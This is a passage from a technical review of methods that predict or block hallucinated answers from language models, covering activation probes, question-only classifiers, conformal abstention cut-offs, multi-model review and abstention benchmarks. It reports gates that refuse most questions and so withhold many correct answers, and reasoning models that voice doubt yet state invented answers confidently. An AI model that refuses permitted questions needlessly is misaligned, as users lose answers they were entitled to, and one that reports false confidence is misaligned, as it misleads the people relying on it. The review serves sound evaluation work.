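Miftakhova and Zaytsev's "soft target" is the share of wrong answers among ten samples, which would be 0.4 for the battle and 0 for the capital. They prove that if grading is correct and the samples are independent, this share is an unbiased estimate of the model's error probability, and no other unbiased estimate has a lower variance. Ten samples give only a rough estimate for one question, with a standard error of about 0.15 when the true probability is 0.4, but these errors partly cancel over thousands of training questions.

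During training, the penalty for predicting a risk p when the target is y is

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

The penalty for a target of 0.4 is smallest when p is also 0.4, so the probe can learn to estimate intermediate risks instead of only separating right answers from wrong ones.

The second part of their method concerns where in the prompt to look. A common approach averages the activation vectors of all the tokens, which gives the name of the lighthouse no more influence than the word "the". An attention probe learns which tokens matter. If the prompt's tokens have vectors h₁ to hₙ and q is a learned vector of the same length, the weight of token j is

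αⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·hₖ)

and the predicted risk is

σ(w·Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ + b)

Suppose a prompt has three tokens, for which w·h is 3, −1 and −1, and b is 0. Only the first token, perhaps part of the lighthouse's name, points to a high risk. The plain average is 0.33, which gives a risk of 0.58. If q·h is 2 for the first token and 0 for the others, the first token gets 79% of the weight, the weighted sum is 2.15, and the risk is 0.90.

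Miftakhova and Zaytsev tested five instruction-trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, each with at most 9 billion parameters, on SQuAD, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The next table shows the AUROCs averaged over the five models.

| Tokens the probe reads | How it combines them | Graded answers per training question | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Plain average | One | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
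| Prompt | Attention | One | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Prompt | Attention | Ten | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Answer | Attention | Ten | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Most of the improvement came from attention. Grading ten answers instead of one added 2 to 3 points on average. On SQuAD, Gemma gained the most, with its AUROC rising from 73.2 to 78.0. On HotpotQA, the smallest Qwen model gained 8 points, but two other models each scored the same with ten graded answers as with one, to a hundredth of a point. That would be an unlikely coincidence for probes trained on different targets.

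Probes reading the prompt scored an average of 4.3 points lower on SQuAD and 6.5 points lower on HotpotQA than the same kind of probe reading the answer. On Natural Questions, they averaged less than half a point lower, and for one Qwen model the prompt probe scored 4 points higher. This is possible because the answer probe reads only the answer's tokens, not the prompt's. Miftakhova and Zaytsev attribute the larger gap on HotpotQA to its questions, which require combining several facts, so that more of the uncertainty arises while the model is writing.

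All the prompts in these three tests included a source text and an instruction to use it. Many of the errors were therefore probably misreadings of that text rather than inventions to fill a gap in the model's memory. An AUROC of 0.78 on SQuAD does not show how well the same probe would do when a user asks about an obscure lighthouse without supplying a document.

The benefit of soft targets also depends on the type of answer. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options, training on ten graded answers lowered the AUROC for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.74 to 0.57. For long answers based on retrieved documents, attention probes trained on single labels had AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.67 across three models. A model has more chances to make a mistake in a longer answer, and one risk score for the whole prompt does not identify which statement will be false.

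### Checking the question while the answer begins

A system does not have to wait for the probe before it starts to write. In the design that Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HALT*, proposed, and later renamed DRIFT, the model begins its answer immediately while a probe assesses the question in parallel. If the risk is low, the answer continues without delay. If the risk is high, the system passes the question to a slower process, such as a stronger model or a search. The added delay in that case is less than the time needed to write one token, by their estimate. The decision still depends on the question alone, even if the model has begun to write. (*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes an unrelated detector, also called HALT, that looks for patterns in the token probabilities of a response.)

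The probe is a small network with 4 to 30 million parameters. It takes as input the activations for every token of the question at one layer, in the middle of the model or somewhat later. Bhatnagar and colleagues chose these layers because they expected the last ones, which prepare the next token, to discard information about uncertainty. On one question set, the probe performed best around layer 20 of 28 in a Qwen model and layer 14 of 32 in a Llama model.

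They trained and tested the probe on three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters and four question sets, and gave the models no source passages. GPT-4o graded one answer to each question. The question-only probe had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.87 and beat semantic entropy in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. A version that also used the answer's tokens did better every time, by 4 points on average. This gap is about the same size as the one on SQuAD, where the prompts included a source text.

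The comparison with semantic entropy slightly favors the probe, because the probe learned from thousands of graded answers to similar questions and semantic entropy needs none. An operator without an answer key for the intended use could compute semantic entropy but not train this probe.

A system can also wait for a little of the answer before checking the risk. On MMLU-Pro, where the answers included several steps of reasoning, Bhatnagar and colleagues trained a probe on questions with complete answers and then tested it with partial answers. Its AUROC was 4.9 points higher with the whole answer than with the first 5%. An operator could therefore repeat the check as the answer grows and stop generation if the risk increases.

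Bhatnagar and colleagues write that their method can detect a lack of knowledge but not mistakes in reasoning or errors that the model learned from false training data. They did not test this claim by scoring these kinds of error separately. It may be too pessimistic, because a probe trained on graded answers can learn that certain kinds of question lead to confident mistakes. The correctness probe of Phillips and colleagues seems to have done this for Qwen. But if the training text contained a single false statement about a lighthouse, the model's activations might not differ from those for a true statement.

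They also expect the method to work better on larger models. As Qwen models increased from 7 to 32 billion parameters, their AUROC improved on MMLU-Pro but stayed about the same on WebQuestions, a set of questions about people, places and other named things. Their evidence for the complete system is weaker, because the January 2026 version of the paper has a placeholder, "xxx", where the improvement in accuracy from passing on risky questions should appear.

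### Predicting from the wording alone

Companies that sell access to a model usually do not reveal its activations, so a predictor for such a model has to work from the text of the question. *Is There No Such Thing as a Bad Question?* (Watson, Cho and Srishankar, 2025) describes one such predictor, HalluciBot, built at the bank J.P. Morgan.

The training data for HalluciBot started from 369,837 questions. GPT-3.5 reworded each question five times, then answered the original and each rewording separately at temperature 1. If any of the six answers was wrong, the original question was labeled "hallucinatory". HalluciBot is a version of RoBERTa, a small language model that classifies text, trained to predict this label from the original question. Creating the labels took about 2.2 million answers, but HalluciBot needs none when a user asks a question.

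Rewording the questions revealed more errors than repeating them. When GPT-3.5 answered each unchanged question six times, it gave at least one wrong answer for 44% of questions. With the rewordings, it did so for 56%, although the accuracy of the most common answer hardly changed. Some of the extra errors may come from rewordings that changed the question's meaning.

HalluciBot's results are modest. It predicted the label correctly for 69.5% of new questions, but a program that flagged every question would have been right 59% of the time, because 59% of the test questions had the label "hallucinatory". HalluciBot's F1 score, which combines the share of its warnings that were right with the share of hallucinatory questions that it flagged, was 76.0, compared with 74.4 for flagging every question. The gain in accuracy shows that a question's wording carries some information about the risk,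 but the F1 score alone makes the predictor look better than it is.

A question also gets the same label whether one or all six of its answers are wrong, so HalluciBot may warn about questions that GPT-3.5 usually answers correctly. Because 94% of the test questions were multiple choice, the test is a poor guide to how well HalluciBot predicts invented dates and titles.

One version of HalluciBot also learned to predict whether the six answers would all agree. Watson and colleagues added this target because agreement on a wrong answer suggests a misconception, while disagreement suggests confusion or a badly worded question. The second target did not help the model predict errors. Accuracy on the test questions was 69.0% without it and 68.7% with it.

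### Whether the model has learned about the subject

Many factual questions are about a named person, place or work, and a model that has learned little about the subject is likely to get the details wrong. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, tested whether this lack of knowledge can be detected when the model processes only the name. They gave the model the phrase "This document describes", followed by the name, and recorded the activations for the name's last token at three layers about three quarters of the way through the network. Their probe, KEEN, used these activations to predict the share of questions about the subject that the model would answer correctly.

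The researchers used 3,472 subjects, with about five questions on each, and tested the probe on subjects it had not seen in training. Across six models of up to 13 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.58 to 0.68. The correlation between accuracy and the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page was only 0.25 to 0.32. The activations therefore predict what a model has learned about a subject better than the subject's fame does. Still, a correlation of 0.64 accounts for only about 41% of the variation in accuracy between subjects.

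KEEN gives each subject one score, regardless of the question. Pythia 12B, one of the models tested, correctly answered about two thirds of a dozen questions about George Washington. A gate that used KEEN alone would have to allow or block all of them. Such a gate should work best on subjects a model has learned almost nothing about, such as the lighthouse. It would do little about the errors that Hu and colleagues studied, in which a model had learned the facts about two well-known scientists but still chose the wrong one.

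When Gottesman and Geva trained a Llama 2 model further on Wikipedia articles about certain subjects, KEEN's scores for those subjects rose, as expected, while those for other subjects tended to fall. The scores also fell as the model hedged on a larger share of questions. These results make it less likely that KEEN merely recognises certain types of name.

In that experiment, and in the one where Kossen and colleagues added a passage, the researchers changed the information available to the model and observed the effect on a probe. Neither experiment shows that the model uses the signal when it answers or declines. To test that, researchers would have to alter the activations directly and see whether the model started to refuse questions it had answered, or to answer questions it had refused. A gate doesn't require the model to use the signal, because the probe only has to predict errors.

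### New questions and other models

An operator cannot train a probe on every kind of question users will ask, and its accuracy on unfamiliar questions depends partly on how much they differ from the training questions. Ji and colleagues trained a probe on some question-answering datasets. It was right 73% of the time on other question-answering datasets and 65% of the time on translation. A probe trained on translation was right only 38% of the time on question answering.

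Transfer between different sets of factual questions looks better. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained simple probes on trivia questions, using activations from after the question and before the first answer token. In models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from three families, the probes also predicted which questions the models would get right in various other knowledge tests, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. KEEN, trained on short questions, also carried over to biographies that two models wrote, where its scores had a correlation of about 0.6 with the share of true claims.

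Bhatnagar and colleagues report strong transfer too, with AUROCs mostly between 0.75 and 0.93 on question sets that the probe had not seen. These figures may not apply to a gate that acts before generation, because the transfer test probably included answer tokens. In the same experiment, a probe trained on all four sets scored 0.94 on TriviaQA. In the main results, the probe that used the answer also scored 0.94 there, while the question-only probe scored 0.87. The scores on the other three sets also match those of the probe that used the answer, to within half a point.

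Kossen and colleagues argue that probes meant for unfamiliar questions should be trained to predict the instability of the model's answers, measured as entropy, rather than their correctness. They trained each probe on one question set and tested it on the others. Across six combinations of model and answer length, the entropy probes detected errors better than the correctness probes by 2 to 10.5 AUROC points. When the training and test questions came from the same set, the two kinds were within 3 points. One possible reason is that correctness probes learn shortcuts that fail on other question sets, such as which topics the model answers badly in the training set. Entropy may be a more general property of the model's state.

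This seems to conflict with Phillips and colleagues, who found that correctness was the better target. But their comparison on TriviaQA used familiar questions and activations from the prompt, while Kossen and colleagues found that entropy was better on unfamiliar questions and, at least for short answers, measured this at the end of the answer. An operator with graded questions from the intended use has good reason to train on correctness. Without them, only entropy is available of the two, and it may also transfer better. Testing whether that advantage holds for a gate that uses only the prompt would require unfamiliar questions and activations from the prompt in the same experiment.

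A probe's weights fit the activations of one model, so each model needs its own probe, but the risk may be partly shared between models. Ji and colleagues used the activations of Mistral-7B to predict the errors of Llama-2-7B on four kinds of task. Accuracy was only 2 to 4 points lower than with Llama's own activations, and on question answering it was 81.0% instead of 82.6%. Much of the signal may therefore reflect how hard a prompt is for models of this kind, rather than a gap specific to Llama. An operator might be able to use a small open model to estimate the risk for a larger, closed one. But this experiment paired two models of the same size and period, and a much stronger model would correctly answer many of the questions that both get wrong.

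None of these researchers trained a predictor on cross-model disagreement. HalluciBot's six "independent agents" are all copies of GPT-3.5, so any disagreement among them comes from sampling and rewording. In principle, researchers could collect answers to the training questions from several models, compute the average distance between one model's answers and the others' (the total uncertainty of Hamidieh and colleagues), and train a probe to predict that distance from the prompt. The training would require no answer key. Unlike an entropy probe, this probe could learn to flag questions on which one model repeats a false answer that the other models do not give, but it would still miss errors the models share.

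## Trials of gates that withhold or flag answers

Some correct answers usually fall above a gate's cut-off, whichever risk score it uses, so the gate's value depends on how many correct answers it withholds for each false answer it stops.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them fabricated, and a gate withholds 70% of the fabricated answers and 20% of the correct ones. It withholds 140 fabricated answers and 160 correct ones, 300 in all. Users see the other 700 answers, of which 60 are fabricated, so selective risk (the error rate among the answers shown) falls from 20% to 8.6%.

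Suppose a better model fabricates only 50 of the 1,000 answers, and the gate still stops the same proportions of right and fabricated answers. Selective risk falls from 5% to 1.9%, but 190 of the 225 withheld answers (84%) are right, compared with 53% before. A cut-off that suited an old model may therefore be too strict for its replacement.

### What a wrong answer costs

Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule for tests that also gives a cut-off for a gate. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence level stated in the instructions. If an answer is right with probability p, giving it earns on average

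p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the expected score of an answer by 1 − t gives p − t, so answering is better than abstaining exactly when p is above t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point when t is 0.5, 3 points when t is 0.75 (the paper gives 2), and 9 points when t is 0.9. This is equivalent to Chow's rule, where the loss for a refusal, c, is 1 − t.

Under the same scoring, a gate loses 1 point for each right answer it withholds and saves the penalty for each wrong one, compared with answering everything. It scores higher than no gate if the penalty is larger than the number of right answers withheld per wrong answer withheld. That number is 1.1 in the first example, which corresponds to a t of 0.53. In the second it is 5.4, or a t of 0.84, so the gate is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 5.4 times as much harm as a right one does good.

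Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the question, the application and the user. They prefer that test-makers state some value of t, even an arbitrary one, because a stated penalty gives a model a single best policy. They also want these penalties in the main tests developers compete on, since a few separate hallucination tests would carry too little weight. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

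### A cut-off chosen from graded questions

The scoring rule requires a probability that the answer is right, which agreement among samples does not directly provide. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) showed how to set a cut-off on agreement without converting it into a probability. Earlier papers on abstention had mostly compared scores and left readers to choose the cut-off.

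In the experiments, Google's Gemini Pro wrote one answer at temperature 0 and ten more at 0.9. Gemini then rated how similar each of the ten was to the first, and the score was the number of matches. If four of the ten agreed with "1887", the lighthouse answer would score 4.

The operator chooses a maximum error rate α and grades the model's answers to n questions. For each possible cut-off, k is the number of those questions on which the system would show a wrong answer. A refusal does not count as an error. The method uses the most lenient cut-off for which

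(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 graded questions and a target of 10%, k can be at most 9. The added 1 allows for the worst case, in which the system gets the next question wrong. The formula also means that no cut-off can meet a 5% target with fewer than 19 graded questions. In the experiments, the system refused every question when it had only 10 or 15 graded ones.

The bound depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the graded questions and the new one are equally likely to come in any order. Random draws from a single pool of questions satisfy it. The bound no longer applies if an operator grades questions about capital cities and users then ask about lighthouses. Even when the assumption holds, the basic bound limits only the average error rate over all the sets of questions the operator might have graded, so an unlucky set can lead to an error rate above the bound.

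The bound also limits errors as a share of all questions, including those the system refuses. Selective risk, the error rate among answered questions, can be much higher. The table shows results with the largest sets of graded questions, 3,200 for Temporal Sequences (puzzles about people's schedules) and 800 for TriviaQA. The last column is the fourth divided by the share of questions answered. "Expected matches" is a version of the score that takes less computation, in which Gemini estimates the number of matches, which can be a fraction, in a single step.

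| Test and target | Score | Refused | Errors among all questions | Errors among answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Expected matches | 33% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Probability of the answer's text | 61% | 3.8% | 9.8% |
| TriviaQA, 20% | Expected matches | 12% | 14.2% | 16% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Expected matches | 65% | 7.1% | 20% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Probability of the answer's text | 54% | 6.2% | 14% |
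| TriviaQA, 10% | Whole-number matches | 100% | 0% | none answered |

Every version met its target. At the 10% target on TriviaQA, however, the version that used expected matches refused 65% of the questions, and about 20% of the answers it gave were wrong. Gemini's error rate without a gate was also about 20%, so refusing questions at random would have worked about as well.

When the system counted matches in whole numbers, it refused every TriviaQA question. This could happen only if Gemini's answer was wrong but matched all ten drafts on more than about 10% of the questions. Such answers would make up at least about half of its errors, though Gemini judged the matches itself and may have counted too many. The cut-off could not be made stricter because ten matches is the maximum. When a model repeats so many of its false answers, a gate based on agreement can meet a strict target only by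 refusing nearly everything.

This is a pre-display gate, since Gemini writes eleven answers before the user sees one, and comparing them takes up to ten further calls. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used separate procedures to set the cut-off for abstaining and the threshold for deciding whether an answer matches the key. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) soon showed how to set both with one collection of graded questions, though the method still assumes that those questions resemble the ones users will ask.

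### Letting other models review or challenge the answer

Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, used several models to decide whether one of them should abstain. Neither of their two proposed methods needs graded questions to set a cut-off.

In the first method, Cooperate, a model answers the question and several reviewers comment on its answer. A judge model then reads the comments and accepts or rejects the answer. The reviewers can be other models, or the same model after it has written background from the viewpoint of a particular field.

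In the second, Compete, other models propose different answers and write a passage supporting each one. The first model then answers the question again once for each passage, with that passage in the prompt. If its answer changes in most cases, the system abstains. A model that switches from 1887 to 1891 after reading an invented passage about the lighthouse probably had little basis for 1887. But the system would still accept a false date that the model holds firmly, and would withhold a correct one if the model is easily swayed.

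Feng and colleagues compared these methods with 11 others, using three models (Mistral-7B, Llama 2 70B and ChatGPT) and four tasks. In 9 of the 12 combinations of model and task, one of the new methods had the highest accuracy on answered questions. The comparison also included a simple probe that read only the model's activations for the question, so it is a pre-generation gate. The next table, calculated from the paper's summary measures, shows what four of the gates would do with 1,000 Mistral-7B answers to MMLU questions.

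| Gate | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers shown | Right answers shown | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the question | 239 | 150 | 264 | 347 | 43.2% |
| Agreement among samples | 234 | 92 | 267 | 407 | 39.6% |
| Cooperate, other models as reviewers | 322 | 111 | 177 | 390 | 31.2% |
| Compete | 421 | 281 | 79 | 219 | 26.5% |

The probe and the agreement gate stopped almost the same number of wrong answers, but the probe withheld 58 more right ones. Cooperate stopped more wrong answers than the probe and withheld fewer right ones. In this test, deciding before generation gave worse results, though the more elaborate probes of 2026 might narrow the difference.

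Compete is the strictest of the four. With ChatGPT on MMLU, it reduced selective risk from about 30% to 5% but answered only 34% of the questions. It withheld correct answers to another 38%, which was more than half of ChatGPT's correct answers. When ChatGPT reviewed its own answers under Cooperate, the system answered 64% of the questions with a selective risk of 16%. Under the scoring rule, Compete scores higher than that version only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 2.5 points.

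The mistakes may also affect some users more than others. Feng and colleagues asked models about elections held in 2023, which they assumed was after the models' training text ended, so the models should have abstained every time. Mistral-7B tended to abstain less often when the election was in Africa or Asia. An average error rate would not show that people asking about those elections were more likely to receive an invented result.

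Cooperate and Compete are both gates that check an answer before the user sees it. With three reviewing models, Cooperate requires five generations: the answer, three reviews and the judge's decision. Compete requires about seven when it uses three alternative answers. Feng and colleagues suggest using a few small models to check a much larger one, so that the reviews add little to the larger model's running cost.

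Later methods, such as those of Xue and colleagues and Hamidieh and colleagues, replaced this exchange of arguments with a numerical distance between answers.

### Whether models abstain by themselves

A gate would be unnecessary if models reliably abstained when they should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing over 35,000 questions that call for abstention. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg/kg, without stating the dog's weight. Others rest on false premises, ask for opinions as though they were facts, concern recent events or have no known answer.

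Kirichenko and colleagues defined abstention broadly, to include asking for clarification, pointing out a false premise and answering only part of the question. A small Llama model classified the responses and was right on 88% of a human-labelled sample.

Results varied greatly between datasets. Some models abstained almost every time on one set of questions with unknown answers, but almost never on a medical set, MediQ. Model size made little difference, as Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had nearly the same average. Models that were more accurate on answerable questions were not reliably better at abstaining either.

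Training a model to reason before answering reduced abstention by 24% on average in two comparisons with ordinary versions of the same models. The reasoning models often invented details that the questions left out. Some gave a definite final answer after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. Letting them reason for longer generally made this worse, although it raised their accuracy on reasoning tasks. In a separate series of models, the training stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers reduced abstention, as expected if grading encourages guessing. A carefully written instruction improved abstention but did not solve the problem.

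*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem can be solved but often fail to abstain when it is unsolvable. A probe might detect that information even when the answer shows no sign of it.

The lighthouse question has a definite answer that the model doesn't know, unlike most of the questions in *AbstentionBench*. The test by Kim and colleagues is closer to that case. In it, two mid-sized models usually admitted no doubt about questions they had got wrong. The models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2024 and early 2025, so its results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

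### Combining an instruction with a gate

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combined an instruction to abstain with a gate that does not rely on the model's own judgement. The gate uses three measurements, each between 0 and 1:

- **A** is the share of three sampled answers that agree with the majority.
- **P** is the overlap in wording between the model's answers to the original question and a rephrased one.
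- **C** is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text.

The "support deficit" is 1 − (A + P + C)/3, and the gate blocks the answer if the deficit exceeds 0.55. The combined system abstains if the gate blocks the answer or the instructed model refuses.

Hintsanen tested the system on 50 handmade questions, most of them with a supplied text. Ten were answerable. The correct response to the other 40 was to abstain, so a system that refused every question would have scored 80%. In those 40, the text lacked the answer, two sources contradicted each other, or the prompt required a confident answer that nothing supported.

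| Share of 50 questions handled correctly | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction or gate | 62% | 70% | 50% |
| Gate alone | 80% | 82% | 76% |
| Instruction alone | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| Both | 98% | 98% | 96% |

The gate alone did about as well as refusing every question. Adding the gate to the instruction made no difference for GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini and improved the result on one question for GPT-3.5-turbo. Hintsanen concludes that the system needs both the gate and the instruction, but also writes that the gate would have no value if a larger test showed no improvement over the instruction alone.

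The gate's main failure was on questions whose sources contradicted each other. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, it let through an answer to seven of the ten such questions. The models repeated one source's claim, so their answers were consistent and used words from the supplied text. Even the lowest values Hintsanen reports for these cases (0.67, 0.46 and 0.26) give a support deficit of 0.54, just below the cut-off.

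The combined system also refused one of the ten answerable questions with both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, because the instructed model had refused it. With GPT-3.5-turbo, it answered one answerable question wrongly and answered another question whose sources contradicted each other. Ten questions are too few to estimate the refusal rate reliably. With one refusal in ten, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If it were 10%, the system would withhold 95 of the 950 right answers in the earlier example.

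A second test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA with no supplied text. C was then always zero, so an answer could pass only if A and P added up to at least 1.35. If the three sampled answers all differed, A was one third and the gate blocked the question whatever P was. The gate refused 98 to 100 of the questions, and Hintsanen counted every refusal as correct and every answer as a hallucination, even if it was true. The test therefore shows that the gate is strict, but not that it can tell true answers from false ones. The gate was useful with GPT-3.5-turbo, which abstained as instructed on only 62 of the 100 questions.

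Hintsanen describes the gate as blocking generation, but it needs several drafts first, so it actually blocks answers from being displayed. The paper reports 22 calls per question, although the steps it lists add up to seven.

### Choosing which prompts to check

Some systems use the prompt to decide whether an answer needs checking. vLLM, an open-source project that makes software for running language models, describes one such system, HaluGate, on its blog. The performance figures are the project's own.

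HaluGate's first stage is a small classifier that identifies factual requests, so that "When was Einstein born?" gets a check and a request for a poem about autumn doesn't. Its 50,000 training examples came from question-answering datasets for the factual class and from creative writing, programming and opinion requests for the other. It classified 96.4% of validation examples correctly and takes about 12 milliseconds to run.

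This stage runs before generation, but it is not a pre-generation gate as the term is used here, because it does not determine whether the model should answer. It also does not predict which answers are unstable. It would put a question about the capital of Portugal in the same class as one about the lighthouse, since both ask for facts.

The second stage checks the finished answer against data the model obtained from a tool, such as a database. In vLLM's example, the tool correctly returns 1887–1889 for the building of the Eiffel Tower, but the model answers 1950. One classifier marks the words the data does not support, and another determines whether they contradict the data or merely go beyond it. By itself, the first classifier misses nearly half of the hallucinations, and about a third of its warnings are false. According to the post, the second classifier removes false warnings, but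 the post gives no accuracy figure for the two together.

The full check typically adds 76 milliseconds and requires no extra generations by the language model. An operator can set HaluGate to block a suspect answer, add a warning to the text, attach a label that other software can read, or only record it. The second stage acts as a gate if it blocks the answer or adds the warning before display.

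HaluGate can't check an answer that the model gave from memory. It can only label a factual answer as unverified, so "1883" and "1887" would get the same label if the model had not looked up the lighthouse. According to vLLM's post, skipping non-factual prompts makes the system 72.2% more efficient when they make up about 35% of requests. If every check took the same time, skipping 35% of them would save at most 35% of the work. The post does not explain the difference.

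### After the gate stops a question

Refusing to answer is the simplest option when the gate stops a question, but the system can also show the answer with a warning, search for information or pass the question to a stronger model. The next table shows how many generations each option requires for 1,000 questions, of which the gate stops 300. With the pre-display gate, the system generates an answer and ten further drafts for every question. The figures exclude the calls needed to compare drafts.

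| Response to the 300 questions | Pre-generation gate | Pre-display gate with ten drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 700 | 11,000 |
| Show the answer with a warning | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| Search, then answer | 1,000, plus 300 searches | 11,300, plus 300 searches |
| Pass to a stronger model | 700, plus 300 by the stronger model | 11,000, plus 300 by the stronger model |

The early gate takes far less compute than a ten-draft gate, but it may withhold more right answers. The difference in the Mistral-7B comparison was 58 right answers per 1,000 questions. If a ten-draft gate saved that many, each would require about 180 extra generations. That might be worthwhile for medical questions but is hard to justify for casual ones.

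In the first example, a warning preserves the 160 right answers that a refusal would lose. But users then see all 200 fabrications, 140 of them with a warning, so the benefit depends on whether they check the answers that carry one. With the better model, 190 of 225 warnings would be on right answers, and users might learn to ignore them.

Searching can recover some of the lost answers. Feng and colleagues tested a system that first decided, without searching, whether to abstain. If it abstained, it retrieved a document from Wikipedia, answered again and repeated the abstention check, refusing the question only if it abstained again. With Mistral-7B and Compete, this reduced the error rate by 21% to 57%, depending on the task and on whether the baseline searched for every question or for none.

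Retrieving a document for every question can make a gate less reliable, because the document may be irrelevant or misleading. Feng and colleagues also tested a gate on MMLU that used the confidence Mistral-7B stated in words. Its selective risk rose from 35% to 49% when every question came with a retrieved document, while Compete's rose only from 26.5% to 28%.

Passing stopped questions to a stronger model keeps coverage at 100% but does not remove all the errors. Suppose the stronger model answers 80% of the 300 stopped questions correctly, giving 240 right answers and 60 wrong ones. The first model's unblocked answers include another 60 fabrications, so the overall error rate is 12%, compared with 20% without the gate and 8.6% with refusals. The user gets 880 right answers, compared with 640 when the system refuses. Under the scoring rule, passing the questions on is better than refusing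 them if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 4 points, before counting the price of the stronger model.
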